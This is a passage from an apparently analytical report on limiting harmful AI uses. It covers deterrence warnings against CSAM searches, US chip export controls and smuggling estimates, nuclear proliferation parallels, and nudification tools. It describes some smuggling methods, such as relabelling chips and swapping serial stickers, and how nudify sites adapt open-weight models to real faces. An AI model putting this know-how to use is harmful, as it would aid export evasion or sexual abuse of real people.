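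The sites were a fraud. About 10,000 people paid about €345,000 in total and received nothing, CTV News reported. Police identified 440 customers, and action was continuing against more than 100 of them, according to Security Affairs' *International police Operation Alice take down 373,000 dark web sites exploiting children*.

Those numbers imply an expected penalty far above the roughly €35 that the average customer paid. Suppose that the lost freedom and income from a conviction are equivalent to losing €50,000. If only 100 of the 10,000 customers were convicted, the chance of conviction would be 1% and the expected penalty €500, about fourteen times the price. If all 440 were convicted, it would be €2,200. Buyers who have never heard of the operation won't take this into account, so the deterrent depends on publicity.

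Nobody knows what the operation did to the wider market. It removed no supply, since the operator had nothing to deliver, but the fake sites may have hindered buyers by taking their money and making them distrust real sellers. The operation helped by exposing customers, some of whom may have had illegal material from elsewhere, and perhaps by frightening off others. It could not expose people who get their files for free.

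### Stopping people at the door

A warning interrupts the search, reminds the person that the material is illegal and often offers confidential help. It costs far less than an investigation and can reach people the police will never identify. Its effect on behavior is hard to test because researchers cannot send volunteers to real CSAM.

For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan, Krone and their co-authors in Australia set up a decoy website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to enter, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first went straight to the landing page. The second saw a written warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18. The third saw the same warning with an animation.

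Among men who saw no warning, 60% tried to access the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the written warning and 38% of those who saw the animation. The written warning therefore stopped more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have continued. If the groups were about equal in size, the five-point difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

This trial is the cleanest evidence that warnings deter people, because the men did not know they were in an experiment and one group saw no warning. But the decoy tested whether men would share an image of a woman in return for legal pornography, and people determined to find CSAM may react differently. The trial also recorded only one decision on one site, so it could not show whether men who turned back went to another site.

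### Repeat searches

Studies on real websites come closer to measuring actual searches for CSAM, but their comparisons are weaker. In February 2021 Pornhub began to show British users a warning when they entered a search term associated with CSAM. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied about 2.2 million sessions that had triggered at least one warning. In 82% of them, the user never triggered another.

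The effect may be smaller than the figure suggests, because the researchers had no data from before the warnings. Some people type a term once out of curiosity or by mistake and would not have repeated it. Some of the flagged terms were ambiguous. The figure also counts sessions, not people, and someone who switches devices or opens a private browser window starts a new session.

Pornhub briefly paused the chatbot, which allows a better comparison. In July 2021, with only the written warning in place, about 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered the warning. The rate was 80 in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 88 in July 2023, when it was off. This suggests that the chatbot helped, but other factors could also have changed between those years, and Pornhub had rewritten the warning twice in the two months before the pause.

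A study of Google Search used a stronger method. Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for CSAM since 2013. The warning at first focused on how to report illegal material, but on 12 February 2025 Google introduced a new version in several countries that stressed the consequences of searching for CSAM and linked to confidential help. Umbach and colleagues compared nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with about 370,000 in five countries where Google never showed a warning. They measured how often people who had searched for CSAM did so again in the same session.

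Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison countries to estimate what would have happened without the new warning:

Effect = change in the countries with the new warning − change in the comparison countries

Suppose the share of sessions with a repeat search fell from 40% to 37% in the countries with the new warning and rose from 40% to 40.8% in the others. The effect would be −3 − 0.8 = −3.8 percentage points. The real estimate was also a fall of 3.8 points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.0. When the researchers used only European countries, the estimated fall was 5.6 points.

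The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers had just three weeks of data from before the change to check this. They abandoned another test, which compared speakers of different languages within the same countries, because it failed the check. News events also affected the comparison. In the fifth week after the launch, the arrest of a former Danish politician probably led many curious people in Denmark, a comparison country, to make a single search, which made the new warning look less effective for a time. Three of the researchers work for Google, which keeps the underlying data private.

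Even so, the 3.8-point fall is encouraging because it is the new warning's effect on top of the old one's. The total effect of having a warning could be larger, but this study cannot measure it.

Better-worded warnings did not detectably reduce searches for CSAM on the dark web. For *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) worked with Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites that blocks searches for CSAM and shows a warning instead. They observed 19.6 million searches over 140 days in 2025, of which 3.1 million triggered a warning. Halfway through, Ahmia replaced its old warning page with one that rotated through nine messages. The estimated effect on the share of searches that triggered a warning was imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the odds to a 13% rise.

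One possible explanation is that earlier measures had already put off the people who were easiest to deter. Between 2017 and 2024, as Ahmia blocked searches for this material and pointed users towards help, such searches fell by 57.7% while total searches on the site doubled. Some of those users may have given up, while others may have switched to a different search engine after finding that Ahmia blocked their searches.

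### Clicks for help

Warnings can also steer people towards treatment. The rates at which they do so differ enormously:

| Service | Share leading to a click for help |
|---|---|
| Pornhub chatbot, UK | About 0.02% of displays |
| Google, nine countries | 0.73% of sessions |
| Google, UK, before and after the new warning | 0.5%, then 1.7% of sessions |
| Ahmia, before and after the new page | 8.7%, then 15.7% of warnings |

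The services count different things, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Ahmia's users may click more often because its page offers little else to click on, whereas Google shows ordinary results below its warning. Tor's anonymity may also make users feel safer asking for help.

A widely shown warning can noticeably increase visits to a helpline even if only a small percentage of people respond. Google's old warning appeared on about 20 million searches a month, though some of those searches were by people looking for news stories. After Google introduced the new warning, the British branch of Stop It Now gained about 33 visitors a day. The Pornhub chatbot displayed its message about 2.8 million times and led to only 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website, but referrals made up around a fifth of the site's new users.

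The Ahmia trial gives the best evidence on wording. On every tenth day of the campaign, the site chose messages at random, so differences in their click rates on those days could not come from the timing or the news. A neutral description of the self-help programme led to clicks 12.2% of the time, and all eight other messages did better. The most successful message told users that searching for and viewing the images further harms children. It raised the odds of a click by 76% compared with the neutral description, which implies a rate of nearly 20%. Part of the overall improvement came from a simpler page layout, since even the neutral message did better than the old page.

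The best message for getting people to seek help may not be the best for making them stop looking. In earlier decoy experiments with legal pornography, warnings about illegality deterred the most people, while messages about harm had smaller and less reliable effects. A threat to trace users is also less persuasive on Tor, because they know it hides their location.

The Ahmia trial did not measure abuse, or whether people who clicked went on to complete the programme. The subtitle of *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report on the trial by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation that took part in it, nonetheless claims that warnings "interrupt and prevent online child sexual abuse at scale". Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite other research suggesting that online therapy and anonymous helplines can reduce the risk of offending. If so, more clicks should do some good, but nobody yet knows how much.

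Not everyone who contacted the helpline after seeing the Pornhub warning wanted treatment. Some were frightened that they were now on a police watch list. Others wanted technical support to get rid of the warning, and a few called to waste the staff's time.

### After the search ends

None of these studies followed people once they left the site. Someone who reads the warning on Google and gives up looks the same in Google's records as someone who closes the page and opens a Tor browser. On Pornhub, most people who received a warning stayed and watched legal videos. That is a good sign, but they may still have searched elsewhere later.

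Fewer searches also may not mean fewer abused children. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had engaged in other aggravating conduct before or during the offence. People who are caught may be worse offenders than those who are not, and the figure doesn't show that looking at images led to the other conduct. The Commission had earlier reported that most research did not find that viewing CSAM, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sexual offences. The judges in *Anderegg* reviewed some of this research and found it inconclusive.

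Warnings fail with some people. In 5,637 Pornhub sessions, users kept searching after repeated warnings. In sessions with eight or more warnings, the share of searches that triggered one was no lower at the end than at the start. Warnings may also lose their effect on everyone else. Scanlan and colleagues found that the response weakened after about three months, perhaps because returning users had stopped noticing the message.

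The evidence best fits the view that warnings influence people who are curious, undecided or already uneasy about what they are doing. Ahmia's higher rate of clicks for help than Google's is consistent with this, even though its users have made the effort to install Tor, because experienced offenders have little reason to use a search engine that hides CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that many of Ahmia's users have moved to the dark web without yet learning how to navigate it. In a survey on the site, about 45% of those looking for CSAM said they were aged 18 to 24, and a sizeable share were under 18.

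### A warning inside an AI service

A closed AI service, such as an online image generator, can step in even earlier than a search engine because the company receives the request before any image exists. When somebody asks for illegal material, the company can refuse, explain why and link to a helpline. A refusal alone prevents that image but gives the person little reason to reconsider and doesn't direct them to help.

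An AI company could also learn more about how well warnings work than Google or Pornhub did. Most of its users have accounts, so it could see whether someone who received a warning tried again a week later or on another device. It could also show different messages at random and compare their effects. None of the four experiments tested a warning inside an AI service, so the size of the effect there is unknown. People might respond more strongly because the company knows who they are. They might also be afraid to click on a link to treatment for the same reason. This is an argument for sending them to an independent, anonymous service that does not report to the company.

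Some people turned away by a closed service will look for an open-weight model instead. Businesses they use in that search, such as search engines and the websites that host models, may still be able to warn them. Unlike a ban on the model, a warning would leave other people free to download it.

It might not have stopped Anderegg, a software engineer who, according to prosecutors, downloaded Stable Diffusion and added components that made it better at producing sexual images. He allegedly ran the model on his laptop, where no company could intervene. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported him in October 2023, after he had allegedly sent the images to a child.

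## Denying chips through export controls

American companies design most of the best AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used that position to limit China's access to advanced AI through export controls. These controls are the most ambitious attempt so far to restrict an AI capability by restricting supply. They have helped keep China's share of the world's AI computing power small, but much of the computing power Chinese companies do have comes from smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

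### Rules on chips and rules on buyers

The rules on chips use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. An exporter generally needs a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, decides some applications case by case and reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

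Other rules depend on who receives a chip or what the buyer will do with it. The best-known is the Entity List, the government's blacklist of foreign organisations. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the list, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

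An export rule on an item restricts supply to every buyer in a country, including hospitals and online shops, while an end-user rule restricts only certain buyers. Both are supply-side controls as the term is used here, because the exporter has to carry them out, but an end-user rule works only if the exporter can tell buyers apart.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that controls aimed only at China's military are ineffective, because the country's policy of "military-civil fusion" means the armed forces can always draw on the best commercial AI. The United States therefore restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. Even blacklisted Chinese universities have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

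### Changes since 2022

| Date | Change to US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test of data-exchange speed and extends the rules to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with chip quotas for many countries; the government never enforces it |
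| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries |

Nvidia designed chips that fell outside the first two versions of the export controls. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China the A800, which matched its A100 in processing but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's speed or make the speed adjustable after the sale, and that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

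BIS (2023) presented the second version of the controls as a way to protect national security by slowing China's military modernisation. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* warned that it would make it harder for China to get the chips that complex AI models need. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 is poor at training models but good at running them. Epoch AI, an American research group, reports in its smuggling study *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China bought almost $18 billion worth of the chip before the United States blocked its sale.

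The H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling it. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both tests, while Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

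- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- the sales will not delay any American order;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment.

The easier terms apply only to buyers in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

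The checks on buyers may not be very strict. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. For nearly twenty years, American officials held that providing computing power over the cloud is not an export, according to Mondaq. Renting was therefore generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was based in China. The blacklisted speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Some companies flew their training data abroad on hard drives to use American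 chips there. People in the industry said this was partly because smuggling had become harder, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The November rule instead requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

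The threshold therefore lets small customers keep renting but rules out frontier training at any one site. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds connected data centres together, so companies cannot avoid it by spreading a job across them. But a Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips would be little use for training a large model, which needs chips to work together, but they would be enough to serve many customers with a finished one.

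Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale there. Megaspeed alone imported more than three times as many chips.

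Suppliers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, doubts that this fully described the company. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies abroad, a newly created Singapore firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

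Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The 50,000 chips that the audit did not find therefore cannot be assumed to have been smuggled.

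A seller that screens its own customers can still lose track of its chips when those customers resell them. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. American rules do not prohibit the sale of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

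### Smuggling

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about a smuggling operation based in the United States, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump announced the H200 sales (The Wire China, 2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five such prosecutions. In one, prosecutors in Houston allege that an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

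In the largest case, prosecutors say that people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which had most of them sent on to China. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025, but these were dummies, according to the indictment. Before American officials visited that December, the conspirators allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swapped them. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

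The size of the order might have exposed the fraud sooner. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a firm in Bangkok. He calculates that servers on this scale would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. But someone has to compare orders with the power supply to notice such a mismatch.

Chinese law does not prohibit selling chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers in China can advertise them. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of these chips in online marketplaces. The controls raise prices, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, and in another, servers worth $50 million sold for $103 million.

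### How many chips got through

Researchers have to estimate the total from known cases. Epoch AI used two methods to do this and measured chips in "H100-equivalents", so that a B200 counts for more than an older model.

The first method starts with known cases of chips being diverted from legal supply chains. Cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its central guess was that investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

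The second method starts with the number of dealers in China and how many chips each sells, following a model that Grunewald built with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, give about 117,000 chips. If 18% of smuggled chips bypass these dealers, the total is roughly 143,000. CNAS's own median for that year was 140,000. For the whole period to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate from this method was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

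Averaging the two produced a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The known cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of roughly 1.2 million. The smuggled share then comes to:

| H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of the compute in China |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
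| 1.6 million | 57% |

These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald includes them and concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's central figure, which would imply a combined share of 47% if Chinese companies also rented about 400,000 H100-equivalents abroad.

The Epoch AI and Grunewald estimates are not independent. Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from Grunewald and thanks him for his comments, and both estimates rely on the same few big cases. If Nvidia found all of Megaspeed's chips, the second-largest case drops out of the smuggling total, although many of those chips would still count as rented. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Shipping records confirm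 far less smuggling than the estimates suggest. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, though it searched only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

### Evidence that the controls slowed China

China remains short of compute even with the leakage. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had. Adding the legal supply brings the compute inside China to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8% to 9% of the world's stock. Including chips rented abroad would raise the share to about a tenth. The share would almost certainly be higher without controls, because China's large technology companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips openly and in bulk.

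Chinese developers have said the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training compute than the leading closed models. The admission is more believable because DeepSeek has little reason to advertise such a weakness.

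A tenfold difference in compute has not produced a comparable difference in models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Kapoor and Narayanan put open models only months behind the leaders. Efficient training methods make up for some of the missing chips, and developers can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one. The shortage probably does more to limit how many people and AI agents a country can serve at once and how many experiments its researchers can run. The controls have therefore been poor at keeping any particular ability out of China but better at limiting how widely Chinese companies can use it.

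### Evidence that they sped up replacement

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed. Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to Mills, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Huang made this argument to President Trump when he lobbied for H20 sales, saying that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips.

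The market shares are weaker evidence than they look. A company that cannot legally sell its best products will lose market share even if its rivals make no progress. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. In 2025 American officials thought Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Its main product was comparable to the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022.

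China's factories progressed faster than American officials expected. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor made using a 7-nanometre process, well ahead of the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the controls were supposed to hold Chinese manufacturers. Separate restrictions on chipmaking machines now limit further progress. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of 2026 that would ban all exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which use an older technology, deep ultraviolet light, to print circuits.

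Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found no sign that China's effort to replace Nvidia weakened in the first months after the H200 decision, as would be expected if American controls were the main reason for it. The sales do help Chinese developers train frontier models now. China may have sought independence even without the controls, or the controls may have convinced its leaders that the United States could cut them off at any time, a belief that later sales could not undo. In either case, selling more chips now gives China compute without making it much more dependent on American suppliers.

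The research firm Rhodium Group described the 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China tried to speed up its efforts to replace foreign technology with its own. So far the American lead in chips has survived, but China has built up an industry that might eventually end it, so the evidence gives some support to both sides of the debate. A government that expects the next few years to decide the contest over AI would value a delay in China's progress more than market share ten years from now.

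### China's pressure on its own buyers

China has also reduced demand for American chips. In July 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip. The government then restricted H20 imports. In September it told the biggest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia product made for China, according to *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips* (*Financial Times*, 2025). In November, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, sources say* (Reuters, 2025) reported that state-funded projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

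These are demand-side controls in form, since they put duties on buyers. They seem to have had an effect and may be one reason so few H200s have entered China, although the American conditions also discourage sales.

But the Chinese government was pressing buyers to change supplier, and it still wanted compute as much as ever. A company that can't buy an H20 will buy a Huawei chip, rent compute abroad or go to a smuggler. A demand-side control would reduce a state's AI capability only if the state wanted less of it, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has tried very hard to make the other want less.

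### Technology and motives in nuclear proliferation

Governments have more experience limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than harmful AI capabilities. Political scientists have long debated whether denying states nuclear technology is more effective than changing their reasons for wanting it.

There is good evidence that access to technology affects whether states acquire nuclear weapons. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states that received sensitive nuclear help, such as a uranium enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire them. Denying such help should therefore prevent some programmes from succeeding. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) doubts that denial can keep working. It argues that almost any state could build simple centrifuges to enrich uranium without foreign help, so the spread of weapons depends mainly on whether states want them.

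Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three kinds of motive for building them: fear of an enemy, the interests of domestic groups such as scientists and generals, and prestige. Other countries can influence some of a state's motives. An alliance can protect a state that might otherwise want its own bomb, and sanctions can make the attempt expensive. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had mostly failed to stop programmes already under way but had discouraged other states from starting one. These successes are easy to overlook because the programmes never began.

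In several cases both approaches were at work:

| Country | Denial of technology | Change of motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | France cancelled the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium | The United States put its alliance and nuclear trade at stake | Gave up the programme |
| Pakistan, 1970s onwards | France withdrew from a similar sale | Fear of India remained | Built centrifuges from stolen designs, then weapons |
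| South Africa, 1970s to 1990s | Suppliers cut off most nuclear trade | Threats nearby faded and apartheid was ending | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Libya, until 2003 | Secret suppliers provided parts, but Libya could not make them work | Sanctions made the programme costly | Gave up the programme |

Nobody can say exactly how many programmes each approach stopped, because governments often combined them. But denial alone did not stop Pakistan or South Africa, both of which wanted the bomb badly enough to find another way to make the material. Denial seems to work best by delaying programmes, which gives diplomats time and governments a chance to change their minds.

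The comparison suggests that chip controls will not end China's AI effort. China already has a large programme and depends less on the United States than South Korea did, so it resembles the states on which Miller found sanctions had little effect. Its motive is also harder to remove, because an AI model, unlike a bomb, can earn money and cure diseases as well as help an army. No ally can offer a substitute for a country's whole AI industry in the way that an American promise of protection could replace a South Korean bomb.

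Miller's finding is more encouraging about the countries through which chips travel. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand trade heavily with the United States and have much less at stake in smuggling than China does. Through the November rule, the United States has warned such governments that it may respond to tolerated evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the blacklist. The threat could do more than another inspection, because local authorities can enter a warehouse at any time. Some authorities are already acting. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China.

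### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

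The draft does not restrict remote access, although the United States restricted remote access to chips a month later. A foreign customer would need a licence to obtain a copy of a restricted model but could still use it over the internet. This gap matters less for models than for chips, because someone who rents a chip can train almost anything on it, while the developer of a closed model can still refuse to serve a customer.

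The two governments are moving in opposite directions on controlling AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the trained parameters of some powerful closed models, and BIS formally removed that control in November, a month after China published its draft. The dispute over chips is getting worse. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures in response to the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

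## Banning tools that make fake sexual images

Chip controls cannot prevent fake sexual images, so governments have tried a range of other measures, most of them since 2024. The European Union has banned nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Britain can prosecute suppliers and users of the tools, South Korea punishes people even for viewing the images, and the United States requires platforms to remove the images. Most of these laws are too recent to judge, but technology companies have been removing the tools for longer, and there is some evidence of how sellers respond.

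### Who makes the tools and who uses them

In 2023, girls in at least nine countries learned that male classmates had turned photographs of them into fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Earlier fakes took skill and a lot of footage, so most victims were famous, but with general-purpose image models one photograph was enough.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the most detailed survey of the market, found 181 websites in March 2026 that made sexual images from uploaded pictures. Together they had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million. The visitor figures are modelled estimates, and someone who visited three sites is probably counted three times in the total.

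Operators typically start with an open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, rather than train their own. People can also use these models at home and, with a technique called low-rank adaptation, teach them to reproduce one person's face from a handful of photographs. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable adapted models of real people.

Some owners run more than one website. The Institute found at least 12 groups of sites that shared an icon file, a sign of common ownership. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. The English registration includes a residential address in Norwich.

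Sites usually offer the first one to five images free, then sell credits at 10 to 50 cents an image or subscriptions at about $10 to $20 a month. Many also pay commission to people who bring in customers. One offers up to 40% of the revenue and claims to have paid out $2.6 million, which would mean its promoters had brought in at least $6.5 million. Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research firm Graphika, could not verify the claim.

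Indicator estimated in July 2025 that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. Phone apps could make the total much larger. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress a photograph. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Many were probably image editors that most people used for something else, so only part of that money came from fake nudes.

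The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms to learn what users want. Some people wanted sexual gratification, often from images of someone they knew, such as a girlfriend, a cousin or an ex. Others wanted to humiliate the victim. One asked for pictures of a teacher so that she would lose her job. On the message board 4chan, users praise people who make images on request as "wizards". People who post in public may differ from a boy who uses an app in private, but a higher price would do little to discourage someone who wants revenge.

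Most victims are women and girls. In a survey by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. UNICEF puts the number of child victims at up to 1.2 million in 11 countries. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* cites a Spanish survey by Save the Children in which one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude before they turned 18. The 6% and 20% figures are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different people different questions.

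Politicians are another common target. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's name and portrait. Many of the remaining cases were old search results that may never have led to an image.

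### Counts of AI-made abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, publishes the most widely quoted figures on AI-made material:

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | – | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of faked images of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

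*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the number of images found per month nearly tripled, from 376 to 1,052. The 40% in the title is smaller because it compares a six-month total with a twelve-month total. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The longer trend is less steady. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the combined total of images and videos rose by 14% in 2025, to 8,029. There were only 13 videos in 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again. An increase in AI videos more than offset that fall, and 65% of these videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

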